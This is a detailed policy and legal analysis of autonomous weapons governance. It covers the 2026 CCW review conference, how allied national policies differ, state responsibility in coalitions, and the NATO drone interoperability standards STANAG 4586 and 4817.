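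The practical objection that more human involvement can make a weapon worse is strong only against a rule that a person must approve every shot. Crews cannot approve each shot against a salvo of missiles, and Russia claims that autonomous weapons can reduce harm in war. But most versions of meaningful human control let people exercise control by setting limits in advance.

By September 2026 the key phrase no longer included the word "meaningful". Negotiators had moved from "context-appropriate human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch had wanted "human" attached to both nouns. According to another United Nations transcript, Greece told the meeting that it preferred the earlier order but could accept the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Losing "meaningful" probably matters less than losing the limit on targets, because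 a commander can check whether a target is a tank but not whether control is meaningful.

### Support for a binding treaty

In September 2025, Brazil read a joint statement for 42 countries that were "ready to move ahead towards negotiations" based on the chair's draft, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 countries in favor of negotiations, including 70 CCW parties, or about 55 percent of all parties.

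The UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4. A 2024 resolution, passed by 166 to 3, set up consultations in New York that included countries that had not joined the CCW. On October 29, 2026, the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. The United States had voted for the 2023 resolution.

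These resolutions are not binding, and fewer countries support a treaty than the 163 that voted yes. "An instrument" can be voluntary, so a government could vote yes and still oppose binding rules. During the November conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries as supporting a binding instrument, though some were only open to negotiating one, according to Jurist, a legal news service.

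Several governments took positions between the two camps. The United Kingdom wanted a new mandate that could "command broad support" and did not call for a treaty at the September meeting. China favored reaching a mutually acceptable mandate by consensus. Türkiye joined the consensus on the experts' text but said the work should not lead to a legally binding instrument. Austria had already argued against such positions, saying that another mandate for discussion would not resolve anything.

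### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW holds a review conference about every five years. Before the seventh one, Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the committee on new weapons, proposed 30 days of negotiations over two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to finish in 2027.

The conference opened on November 16, and Russia immediately held it up with a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). A clear majority backed Schialer's proposal that week, but it then lost one part after another. The most detailed account is Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, whose sympathies are plainly with the treaty's supporters. It gives these stages:

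| Time | Proposed task for 2027 and 2028 |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
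| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Russia's chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions allowing negotiations of any kind. The conference ended just before 5 a.m. on November 21.

A mandate to "elaborate" an instrument can still lead to a binding treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly told a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later it had a binding treaty. That committee knew it was writing a convention, whereas the CCW group does not know what kind of instrument it is writing. According to Jurist, the group will meet in 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Any party can object to the draft, the recommendation or the final decision.

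Accounts of the outcome differ on who was responsible and how bad it was. The Guardian's report, as Bot Mutiny summarizes it, attributes the collapse to Russian objections. Jurist and Løvold also blame the United States, which favored voluntary norms. Both accounts can be right, because Russia blocked the treaty at the end and the United States had helped to weaken the text beforehand. Switzerland, which presided, called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the failure to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The group did make progress, since its task has moved from listing the elements of an instrument to drafting one, but that is a small step for three years' work. The countries that stopped a treaty in November can also stop it again in 2028.

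### A treaty outside the CCW

Countries that want binding rules can negotiate them outside the CCW, as they have done before. After CCW members agreed only to tighten the convention's rules on landmines in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a complete ban, which they finished the next year. Norway led similar negotiations on cluster munitions, which produced a treaty in 2008.

The General Assembly offers another route. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. The treaty's supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it by vote within days. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could do the same with a CCW draft that one or two countries had blocked, provided they had not already weakened it to win those countries over.

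Russia argues that discussing the subject in other forums would be counterproductive. The argument is self-serving, because Russia has a veto in the CCW, but it has some merit. The CCW brings together most of the countries that build these weapons, and governments that voted for talks within the CCW might not vote to bypass it. Løvold concludes that supporters will now have to look outside the CCW. A sensible compromise would be to use the two years to write a strong text, and to decide in advance to take it to the Assembly if the CCW blocks it.

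### What inspectors could check

Inspectors can count missiles or take samples at a chemical plant, but they can't see from the outside whether a drone can choose its own targets, and a software update could add that ability after an inspection. Access to the software would help, but governments and companies guard it closely. Türkiye insisted in September that nothing in the experts' report should require countries to share source code or training data.

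Some parts of a treaty would be easier to check. Governments could publish how they conduct weapon reviews, what limits they set on how long and over what area a weapon may operate, and which weapons they export. Inspectors could confirm that a weapon has a working radio receiver and a timer that ends its search, but they could not confirm that soldiers leave the timer on.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to check individual strikes in 2013. Each country would keep a record of every engagement, including the evidence that a person controlled it, and would deposit only a cryptographic hash of the record. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. If a strike later came under suspicion, the country would hand over the record, and inspectors would compare its hash with the deposited one.

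This would make it hard to rewrite a log after a scandal, and it would do so without revealing secrets about every other strike. It would not detect an entry that was false from the start or a strike that nobody recorded. The records would also contain the least information about attacks by jammed drones.

A treaty can be worth having even if compliance is hard to verify. The ban on blinding lasers has no inspections, and the rule against killing prisoners is useful although nobody can monitor every battlefield. Verification matters more when cheating brings a large advantage, as it could in a war where jamming stops every drone that needs an operator. Rules about what a weapon may attack would be somewhat easier to enforce than rules about what its operator must understand, because investigators can see what the weapon hit.

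### A treaty without the main military powers

The best argument against such a treaty is that the countries most likely to use autonomous weapons on a large scale would stay out, while their neighbors gave up weapons they might need. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland all decided to leave the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia, which never joined. Mines are useful to a defending army, but drones that work under jamming could be considerably more useful, so the pressure to leave an autonomous weapons treaty would be greater.

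Supporters can point to the mine ban treaty's earlier record. The legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost disappeared, and the United States, which did not join, used hardly any for three decades after 1991. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise make them harder to buy and more embarrassing to use, and it would give courts a clearer standard than the current general rules. Limits on sales would matter most in places like Libya, where the fighters import their drones. However, a treaty might not have stopped the Turkish-made Kargu-2, since Türkiye opposes binding rules.

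Without Russia, China and the United States, the treaty would probably do little to change how those countries fight a major war. It could still slow the spread of autonomous antipersonnel weapons to smaller armies, militias and police forces. Members would have less reason to leave if the treaty let them defend against missiles automatically and send drones to search for tanks, as the ICRC's proposals would. A ban on all autonomous weapons would be simpler to explain, but the countries closest to Russia would be the least likely to sign it.

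## Joint operations between allies with different rules

A treaty without the United States would bind some of its allies but not others, and opinion within NATO is already split. Sixteen of NATO's 32 members, including France, Germany and Italy, were among the 42 countries behind Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), which were ready to move toward negotiations. The United Kingdom did not join them, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. In a war, one of the 16 might have to supply the base or the data for a weapon that it would not use itself.

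### What allied policies would permit

Suppose an army has a drone that searches a few square kilometers of open country for up to 20 minutes without a radio link and attacks any vehicle that matches its profile for tanks. The US standard, which requires appropriate levels of human judgment, permits such a drone if senior officials approve it and commanders set sensible limits.

The British standard sounds stricter. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe and Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry's instructions for carrying out that policy, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, add that this involvement must achieve meaningful human control. But JSP 936 does not list acceptable and unacceptable weapons, because the ministry thinks compliance depends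 on how a system does something rather than what it does. JSP 936 accepts limits on area, time and function as ways to bound a system's behavior, so the tank drone could qualify without a link. Projects with severe or critical ethical risk need approval from one of the ministry's most senior civil servants or, exceptionally, a minister.

Australia does not prescribe a fixed human role either. Under the Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), an "Accountable Officer" chooses a suitable "control model" for each system. The policy's examples range from direct human oversight to machines teaming with other machines. A person is always accountable for the outcome, and officials must document each handover of that accountability, such as when a drone moves from acquisition into service.

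NATO's six principles for responsible AI commit its members to "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and to clear human responsibility. They are a baseline and do not change national obligations. The tank drone might have most trouble meeting the governability principle, which calls for the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves. Nobody can do that remotely once the drone is out of contact. A separate NATO plan applies the same principles to autonomous systems and also aims for allied forces to be able to manage different levels of autonomy together.

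Austria, which belongs to the EU but not to NATO, wants a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons. In a 2024 submission to the UN, Austria proposed banning weapons whose effects people cannot adequately explain, predict or control, and those that select and attack people in a way that violates human dignity. Other autonomous weapons would have to remain under meaningful human control. Their users would need to understand the weapon, assess the surroundings and, where necessary, limit the duration, area, number of engagements and types of target. Austria (2025) again called for a ban on unpredictable weapons and argued that existing law is not sufficient or clear enough.

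| | Drone that searches for tanks | Same drone, searching for soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Allowed after the senior review | Allowed after the same review |
| United Kingdom | Probably allowed with tight limits | Not ruled out, but much harder to justify |
| Australia | Probably allowed after a legal review | Not ruled out |
| NATO principles | Left to each member, which needs an answer to the missing link | The same |
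| Austria's proposal | Possibly allowed with tight limits | Probably banned |

These are interpretations of general wording, and a government could reach a different one. Still, the policies seem to differ less over the tank drone than the argument in Geneva suggests. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, calls the American, British and NATO formulas "siblings, not three crisp alternatives". The policies differ more on who must approve the drone and what evidence that person needs.

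These differences can matter a great deal when one country uses another's software. The Cove describes an Australian commander in a coalition headquarters who receives a target recommendation from an ally's AI system, with a reported confidence of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to authorize the strike, including 30 for the legal officer's review, and asks, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" According to the article, published Australian doctrine contains no answer, and in practice Australians work to whatever standard the ally has built into the tool. The article suggests adding a second approver for some recommendations from allies and having a legal officer ask whether Australia's own rules of engagement allow the strike.

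The British try to settle this earlier. JSP 936 uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for good practice. Before British forces use foreign AI or data, the senior officer responsible for AI must be satisfied that it meets British policy. When Britain shares its own AI with an ally, that officer should be satisfied, "as far as possible", that the ally will use it in line with the policy. The weaker requirement for sharing is realistic because Britain can refuse to use a foreign tool but has much less control over how an ally uses a British one.

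### The European Defence Fund's exclusion

The EU has a binding rule that limits funding for autonomous weapons, not their use. The European Defence Fund pays for joint military research and development and has about €9.5 billion for 2021 to 2027. Article 10(6) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021) bars the fund from paying for work on lethal autonomous weapons that lack "the possibility for meaningful human control" over the choice and engagement of targets in strikes against humans. Turek (2024), in *The European Defence Fund*, calls this regulation the first binding EU act to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons.

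The exclusion is narrow. A weapon needs only the possibility of human control to qualify for funding, so a drone could arguably qualify if an operator approves each target in one mode and the software selects targets in another. The regulation is unclear on whether an attack on a tank with a crew inside counts as a strike against humans. The Fund can still pay for early warning systems and defensive countermeasures, and member states can develop an excluded weapon with their own money.

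The rule probably influences joint projects most, which normally need at least three companies or institutes from three countries. If one partner wants a drone that hunts for soldiers without human control, the consortium has to leave that function out or give up the grant. In December 2025 the EU opened the Fund to Ukraine, so the exclusion also applies to Ukrainian drone makers that take part.

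The Fund ends in December 2027. The Council of the European Union's *Revised Presidency text on Chapter VII section 2 (Defence)* (2026) is part of the negotiations on a European Competitiveness Fund, whose regulation would repeal the current one. The exclusion will then lapse unless lawmakers write it into the new regulation.

### The cluster munitions precedent

Allies have dealt with a similar split over cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Many of these bombs fail to explode on impact and can later harm civilians who find them. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans their use, production, storage and transfer, and forbids its parties to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone else to do these things. The United States never joined, but most of its NATO allies did.

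Article 21 was meant to make joint operations with non-members workable. A witness told Canada's parliament (openparliament.ca) that it allowed countries such as Canada, which expected to keep fighting alongside non-members, to join the treaty. Members must urge non-members to join and make their best efforts to discourage them from using cluster munitions. But members may take part in joint operations with countries that might use them. The Cluster Munition Coalition (2011), which campaigns for a strict reading of the treaty, accepts that this point is undisputed.

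Even in a joint operation, a party may not develop, produce or acquire cluster munitions, or itself stockpile, transfer or use them. It also may not expressly request their use when the choice of munition is exclusively its own. A Canadian officer under fire could therefore ask for American air support, knowing that the Americans might drop cluster bombs, but could not ask for cluster bombs if the choice were the officer's alone.

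Countries disagree about acts between these two, such as refueling a bomber that carries cluster bombs. According to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Interpretative Issues and the CCM* (2013), Australia and Canada thought that Article 21 could override the ban on assistance. Their textual argument is reasonable because the permission for joint operations applies "notwithstanding" the treaty's main prohibitions, and the list of exceptions to it does not mention assistance. The ICRC replies that the article has to be read as a whole, and that a country's duty to do its best to discourage the use of these weapons is hard to reconcile with helping to deliver them.

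The Convention on Cluster Munitions does not explicitly mention transit or foreign stockpiles. By 2013, at least 33 countries that had signed or joined it, including Austria and Belgium, had stated that it bans one or both, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Interpretative Issues and the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions*. The Cluster Munition Coalition (2024) still counted a majority for this view and a small number against, judging by countries' statements and actions.

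Practice has varied more than these statements. The United States removed its cluster munitions from Norway and British territory by the end of 2010. It kept some at a depot in Germany, which is also a party to the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and reportedly sent shells from there to Ukraine after deciding in 2023 to supply them. British law makes it a crime to breach the treaty's prohibitions but gives people in joint operations a defence. In a June 2025 debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Cluster Munitions Convention*, a member of Parliament doubted that Article 21 would survive a legal challenge.

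The precedent is encouraging for coalitions because the allies kept operating together, but after more than 15 years they still do not agree on what counts as assistance. A treaty on autonomous weapons could avoid some of this disagreement by explicitly covering bases, transit and shared data. Shared data matters more for autonomous weapons than for cluster bombs, which need an ally's data no more than other bombs do. An autonomous weapon may depend on an ally's sensors to find the area it should search.

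### A launch from an ally's territory

State A refuses to use autonomous weapons. Its ally B is at war with a neighboring country and keeps drones at an air base in A. One of A's surveillance aircraft reports an enemy supply convoy near a town across the border, and B launches a drone from the base to search the area for army trucks. The drone hits a bus and kills the passengers.

A's policy does not make B's launch unlawful. Under Article 16 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, A is responsible for helping B only if three conditions are met, any of which could fail: B committed an internationally wrongful act, A knew the circumstances of that act, and the act would also have been wrongful if A had done it.

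B may have done nothing unlawful, because a reasonable mistake about a target is generally not a violation. That would change if B knew its software often confused buses with trucks and launched anyway onto a road full of civilian traffic.

A's knowledge is harder to assess. A knew that B had autonomous drones and that such drones make mistakes, but it could have known both without knowing that B was about to launch an indiscriminate attack. If A had seen the search area, the target profile and the error rate, it would be much closer to the required knowledge. The Commission's commentary also requires A to have intended its help to facilitate the wrongful act. Many lawyers think knowledge should be enough, partly because allies rarely intend each other's violations.

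The last condition matters if A has joined a treaty that bans autonomous weapons and B has not. A launch by B that only the treaty prohibits is not wrongful for B, so Article 16 does not apply. A could still breach the treaty itself if it forbids assistance, as the cluster munitions convention does.

The Geneva Conventions separately require countries to "respect and to ensure respect" for their rules. The ICRC interprets this to mean that A must not help if it expects violations, and must also do what it reasonably can to prevent them. A can breach this duty without intending any violation. The United States accepts that countries must not encourage violations but rejects a general legal duty to make other countries comply. On the ICRC's view, the second launch is much riskier for A than the first, because once A knows about the bus, it can't keep sending data without asking what went wrong.

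A may also be responsible for its own conduct. If its analysts mistook the bus for a truck and passed on the bus's position, A may have failed to take precautions. Supplying data for specific attacks could also make A a party to the war and make its air base a lawful target.

| What A does | When it may be liable | What it could demand beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts the drones | If its own law or a treaty forbids this | A list of the weapons, and the results of B's legal reviews and tests |
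| Permits the launch | If it knows that the planned search would be unlawful | Consent for each type of mission, with limits on targets, area and time |
| Sends the data | If it knows the data will support an unlawful attack, or is careless about its accuracy | A person who confirms each target, and an expiry time for the data |
| Continues after the bus | If it ignores a known risk of further violations | Access to the logs, and a right to suspend launches |

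These demands would also give A more knowledge, and therefore more legal exposure, so its government might prefer not to ask. But avoiding the obvious questions would weaken A's position under the duty to ensure respect, because A could then hardly argue that it had done what it reasonably could.

Germany's highest court considered a real case of this kind in July 2025. American drone strikes in Yemen had relied on a satellite relay station at Ramstein, a US air base in Germany, and two Yemenis whose relatives died in a 2012 strike wanted Germany to do more to prevent such strikes. The drones were remotely piloted, but the question about the host country was the same. The Federal Constitutional Court held that Germany can have a duty to protect people abroad if there is a sufficient link to German state authority and a serious danger of systematic violations of international law. It rejected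 the complaint because it found no such danger. By that standard, a single strike on a bus would probably not create a duty, but a series of similar strikes might.

### Senator Gallego's letter

B also has something to lose. On June 12, 2026, a week after President Trump ordered the update of Directive 3000.09, Democratic senator Ruben Gallego warned Defense Secretary Hegseth in a letter that a weaker directive could harm American alliances. Fewer safeguards and rushed reviews could lead to friendly fire and to the deaths of civilians in countries that host US forces (Gallego, 2026). Those countries might then restrict or withdraw American access to their bases and airspace.

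Gallego added that an enemy might try to cause such an incident by manipulating "hastily fielded systems". This is plausible because tricking one drone into attacking a village near an American base might be enough to make the host government close the base.

The letter contained six questions, with answers due by June 26. Gallego asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including attacks that result from the recommendations of decision support systems. He also asked whether the department had briefed allies on autonomous weapons stationed in or passing through their territory, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

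The department does not appear to have published a reply. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defense official as saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The 2023 directive does not require this, and an ally that relied on the statement when it agreed to host such weapons could be misled.

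Host countries have refused to let allies use their territory or airspace before. In 1986 France and Spain would not let American bombers cross their airspace to attack Libya, so the bombers, which took off from Britain, had to fly around both countries. In 2003 Turkey's parliament refused to let US troops invade Iraq from Turkish territory. Both refusals concerned a whole operation, but a host can use the same power to set conditions on a type of weapon. How freely it can do so depends on the basing agreement, and older agreements may leave much of the daily use of a base to the visiting force.

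Compensation for the host country's civilians is only partly settled. Under NATO's 1951 agreement on visiting forces, if foreign troops on duty accidentally injure someone in the host country, the host pays the claim and normally recovers 75 percent from the country that sent them. The agreement excludes war damage in a conflict to which the NATO treaty applies, and an autonomous weapon would be most likely to cause damage in such a conflict.

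### Caveats in earlier wars and with shared data

National caveats are restrictions a government places on what its forces may do in a coalition. They have allowed countries with different rules to fight together. In Afghanistan, German troops mostly stayed in the north. In the 2011 air campaign over Libya, Swedish jets took reconnaissance pictures but dropped no bombs. Coalitions also commonly have national officers, known as red card holders, who can keep their own country's forces out of a particular strike.

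Commanders in Afghanistan complained that caveats, the limits countries set on the use of their forces, kept them from sending troops where they needed them. Countries with fewer restrictions faced more of the danger. But the coalitions held together, and differences over autonomous weapons are unlikely to do more damage than differences over who would fight in Helmand.

A can fairly easily apply a caveat to people by ordering its soldiers not to launch B's drones or load their target profiles. A caveat on territory is also clear, though B will value a base on A's territory less if A can stop launches in the middle of a battle. Allies need a different precaution against friendly fire. They have to tell each other where and when a drone will be searching, so that each can keep its own vehicles away. The planners in 2003 did not do this well enough for the Tornado and the Patriot batteries.

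Shared data is the hardest part. If A's radar feeds a common picture of the battlefield, other countries' sensors may feed it too, and B's drones and artillery may both use it. A could mark its data as unavailable for autonomous attacks, but B would then have to maintain two pictures, probably under jamming, and A could not easily check that it did. A more practical limit, based on the cluster munitions treaty's rule on requests, might let A contribute to the general picture but not send data specifically to start an autonomous search. Some of A's data would still support attacks that A would not carry out itself.

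A's officer also has less time to use a red card. An officer who reviews tomorrow's list of airstrikes can object to one of them, but nobody can review a target in advance if a drone finds it ten minutes after launch. A's officer would have to object to the search area or the target profile instead. This is a workable form of control, and it is close to what Austria and the ICRC want commanders to do, but A would need to understand B's software well enough to judge the search area and profile.

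A country under attack will find it hardest to insist on its caveats. Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025 because of the threat from Russia. Germany, which is setting up a brigade there, remains a party, so German soldiers may have to fight beside a host that is free to use a weapon they are banned from using. Article 21 of the convention allows this. Autonomous weapons have no equivalent provision, and an ally using drones to hold off an invasion is unlikely to stop to negotiate one.

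Different rules therefore look manageable for most coalition operations, provided governments agree on bases and data in peacetime. The tank drone would need few caveats, since even Austria's proposal might permit it. A drone that searches for people would need many more, and it is also the most likely to cause the kind of incident Gallego described. An ally might close its bases after such an incident even if it had agreed to the whole policy.

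## NATO standards for controlling another country's drones

Allies can agree in advance on what a partner may do with one of their drones, but the partner's crew also needs equipment that can send commands the drone will carry out. NATO addresses this need through standardization agreements (STANAGs). STANAG 4586 covers uncrewed aircraft, and the newer STANAG 4817 mainly covers drones on and under the sea.

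### What signing a STANAG does

A STANAG records an agreement among several or all NATO members to apply a common standard. Each country ratifies it separately and can do so "in whole or in part, with or without reservation", according to a draft third edition of STANAG 4586. Two countries can therefore ratify the same STANAG but adopt different parts of it.

A country counts as having implemented STANAG 4586 once it has issued an order requiring all relevant equipment it buys to meet the standard. The order applies only to future purchases, so an air force could go on flying its existing incompatible drones for years.

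New equipment may also be incompatible. The draft describes two drones that can both send images directly to an ally but use different image formats. NATO's *Standard Interfaces of Unmanned Aircraft (UA) Control System* (2017), the current edition, keeps the draft's warning that compliance alone "enables, but does not achieve full interoperability". The standard does not cover how skilled operators must be or how a force plans to use its drones.

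NATO's *Conformance Test Criteria for AEP-84* (2017) explains how to test equipment against the standard and provides for a list of systems that pass. The list helps planners choose equipment for a joint operation, but it doesn't show whether two countries' crews will understand each other.

### Five levels for uncrewed aircraft

Countries used to buy each type of drone with its own control station, radio link and message formats. The NATO standard STANAG 4586 defines a common set of messages between the station and the drone. When an operator enters a new altitude, the station sends a standard message. A translation program written for that type of drone converts the message into the drone's own commands, and the radio link carries them to the drone. With this common interface, engineers need 20 connections to link ten types of drone with ten types of station, one for each type, instead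 of 100, one for each pair.

The draft defines five levels of interoperability. A frigate working with an ally's surveillance drone might use them like this:

| Level | What the partner can do | On the frigate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receive the drone's data second-hand | The ally's ground station forwards the video |
| 2 | Receive the data directly from the drone | The frigate's own antenna picks up the video |
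| 3 | Control and monitor the payload | The crew points the camera |
| 4 | Control and monitor the aircraft, except for launch and recovery | The crew sends the drone on a new route |
| 5 | Control and monitor launch and recovery | The crew lands the drone on deck |

Levels 2 and above require a radio terminal on the frigate that works with the drone's. The levels are otherwise independent, so the frigate's crew could control the camera while the ally keeps flying the drone.

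The draft counts both cameras and weapons as payload and includes messages for operating them. "Level 3" could therefore mean control of a camera or of a missile, so allies who promise each other Level 3 access need to specify which.

American and British forces used a Level 4 interface in a 2021 demonstration described in Unmanned Systems Technology's *Interoperability Successfully Demonstrated Using Unmanned Systems* (2021). Several of their control systems passed tactical control and planning tasks to one another, and a small Puma drone relayed the connection. The vehicles included boats and underwater drones, which STANAG 4586 was not written for.

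### STANAG 4817 and its layers

STANAG 4817 divides command and control into three layers, each with its own volume of the standard. *NATO's Digital Ocean* (Trevethan, 2025), a NATO official's slides for a naval conference, shows how an order passes down through them. The top layer connects national command systems and starts from the effect a commander wants, such as knowing whether anyone has disturbed a seabed cable. The middle layer turns that effect into tasks for particular drones, such as surveying a ten-kilometer stretch. In the bottom layer, a vehicle's control system turns each task into actions, such as following a search pattern at a certain depth, and reports on their progress. Aircraft still use STANAG 4586 for this last step.

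The common interfaces sit at several of these layers, so a navy could in principle keep its own command system and still give tasks to an ally's drones, or replace a drone without replacing the software above it. The developers first had to agree on a common data model, so that a "contact" means the same thing in every navy's system. That work was part of the 2024 plan in *Surface Unmanned Systems and the Role of Autonomy's Effect*, a presentation by Sawyer, the chairman of NATO's group on maritime drones.

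Navies used the standard in exercises well before ratifying it. In June 2025, a NATO task force in the Baltic used the standard's protocols to send positions and contacts from uncrewed boats and underwater drones into a shared picture of the area (Janes, *STANAG 4817 completes NATO’s MUS jigsaw*, 2025). A much larger test followed that September in Portugal, where two linked exercises brought together 37 countries and 276 uncrewed systems (Navy Leaders, *REPMUS 2025 and Dynamic Messenger Taking Giant Strides Towards NATO Interoperability*, 2025).

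NATO's Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation (CMRE) ran the connections in Portugal. More than 200 platforms and sensors joined its network, which processed several thousand messages a minute, according to CMRE's *Interoperability Technology Demonstrations*. The 200 and the 276 count different things, so the gap between them does not show that dozens of drones failed to connect. CMRE calls the test a success and reports no failures.

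The standard was still a draft then, according to CMRE's *Maritime Unmanned Systems Enablers*, and that October Janes said it was in the final stages of development before possible ratification. It probably remained unratified the following summer, because an August 2026 catalogue of NATO standards in force, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, lists no standards between STANAG 4816 and STANAG 4820.

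### A ship takes over another navy's drone

Suppose a Danish ship has launched an underwater drone to search for mines around a power cable in the Baltic. The ship has to leave, and a Polish ship takes over the drone.

Before a Polish crew can take over an underwater drone from a Danish crew, it has to make contact with the drone. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, so the drone must either surface or communicate by sound, which carries very little data. JANUS, a separate NATO standard for underwater signals, lets equipment from different makers discover each other. The Danish crew then releases control and the Polish crew accepts it. Both crews must agree on when this happens, or the drone could receive conflicting orders or none.

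Once the Polish crew has control, the drone reports its position and what it has found. The crew gives it a new area to search, and the drone's contacts appear in the picture shared with other allied ships. The table shows which of these steps the standard would cover.

| What the Polish crew needs | What STANAG 4817 offers |
|---|---|
| Position, course and speed | Common messages, which CMRE used in Portugal |
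| Contacts the drone has found | The same |
| A way to change the drone's task | Messages for tasking, including during a mission |
| Sensor data | Common formats, though large files may have to wait until the drone surfaces |
| Authority to use force | Possibly a way to transmit it, but governments have to grant it |
| Rules of engagement | The same |
| Evidence that the software is safe | Apparently nothing, so Denmark would have to supply it separately |

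On the use of force, Trevethan lists "Authorities" and "ROE" (rules of engagement) among the information in the standard's framework. But a message can only pass on a decision that somebody has made. If the drone carries a charge for destroying mines, Denmark might let the Polish crew search with it but not set off the charge. The standard might carry that restriction to the Polish ship, where the crew's software would have to display it and preferably enforce it. The two governments would have to decide whether a Polish captain could override it in an emergency.

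Transferring control of a drone to another country's crew is easier than showing that the crew can operate it safely. Denmark may have tested the drone thoroughly, but with Danish operators and a Danish control station. A Polish crew using different screens could misread a warning that the Danes would have recognized, and the Danish tests would not reveal that risk.

In February 2026, the standards body ASTM International (2026) announced a NATO-funded project to find gaps in the existing standards for uncrewed boats. Inside Unmanned Systems' *NATO AIS Fund Awards IDE-led Project to Accelerate USV Standardization* lists shared expectations about safety and the evidence for it among the issues slowing allied use of these boats. Without shared expectations, every country that borrows a drone has to repeat its owner's tests or trust the results.

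### Handing over a goal

Remote control is easier to share because the partner decides what the drone does at each moment. A planned route is also fairly easy to share because under STANAG 4586 it is mostly a list of waypoints, and an allied officer can check on a map whether it crosses a shipping lane. Under the draft, the operator also chooses beforehand what the aircraft will do if it loses its link, such as flying a set route home.

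The partner gives a more autonomous drone a goal, and the software works out the path. The Polish crew might tell the drone to find anything unusual within 500 meters of the cable. One manufacturer's drone might report every lobster pot, while another's reports only metal objects more than a meter long. Both would have received the same valid message and replied in the correct format. A Danish operator would know from experience how to phrase the task for a Danish drone, but taking over the controls does not give the Polish crew that knowledge.

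Transferring control also complicates what happens when the link is lost. A drone instructed to return to the ship that launched it may head for a Danish ship that left hours ago. When the Polish crew takes control, it has to either keep the drone's existing fallback instructions or replace them.

The consequences are more serious when the drone is armed. The order "Keep hostile boats out of this area" might lead one uncrewed vessel to follow an intruder and another to fire at it. If the software selects the targets, the handover gives the receiving country an autonomous weapon, which its own policy may treat differently. Allies could reduce the risk by letting a partner tighten, but not loosen, the owner's limits on each drone's targets, area and time. The partner would still need training on that type of drone.

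Sawyer advised navies that "we must build trust in peacetime" because they should not wait for a crisis to develop autonomy. The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which runs many of the alliance's networks, likewise counts training and procedures as part of interoperability (NCIA, 2026). It explained this during an annual test of allied command systems, which drew more than 4,000 participants from 46 countries according to Allied Command Transformation (2026), the NATO command that organizes the event.

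### The counter-drone trials of 2026

Most of the figures published in 2026 come from trials of defenses against drones. The technical problem is similar to that of controlling another country's drones, because one country's radar may find a drone, another's software identify it and a third's interceptor destroy it. The defenders also have to recognize allied drones, as Patriot crews had to recognize allied aircraft in 2003.

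The Technical Interoperability Exercise took place in the Netherlands from May 11 to 22. According to NCIA's *Allies and industry test the latest counter-drone technology during NATO exercise* (2026), about 300 people and 40 companies took part, with more than 60 commercial systems and 40 command-and-control programs. The companies came from 11 NATO countries, and Ukraine and Australia joined as partners.

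Sixty systems and 40 programs make 2,400 pairs, far too many to test properly in 12 days. With a common standard, engineers can check each product against the shared network instead of testing every pair. NCIA assessed whether sensors fed the command software correctly, whether tracks stayed stable, how well systems identified drones and whether the whole chain from detection to engagement worked. That last test matters because two products can each handle the standard's messages correctly and still interpret them differently in a fight.

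Systems that did well could go on to Baltic Trust, an exercise with troops in Latvia from August 3 to 14. There NCIA measured how quickly the systems detected targets, how continuously they tracked them and how accurate their data was. Captain Joe Pisoni, a US Navy officer who directs the wider series of trials, told NCIA (2026) that "technical interoperability is only the starting point".

Allied Command Transformation's *Layered Counter-UAS Initiative* describes trials from the same series in Romania in April and Finland in June. In Romania, companies and allied forces tested their equipment against drones that imitated Russian tactics and equipment. The Finnish trial linked separate counter-drone units, each with its own sensors and weapons, so that commanders could eventually deploy them as one network. The series works in three-month cycles, which is much faster than the pace of a STANAG.

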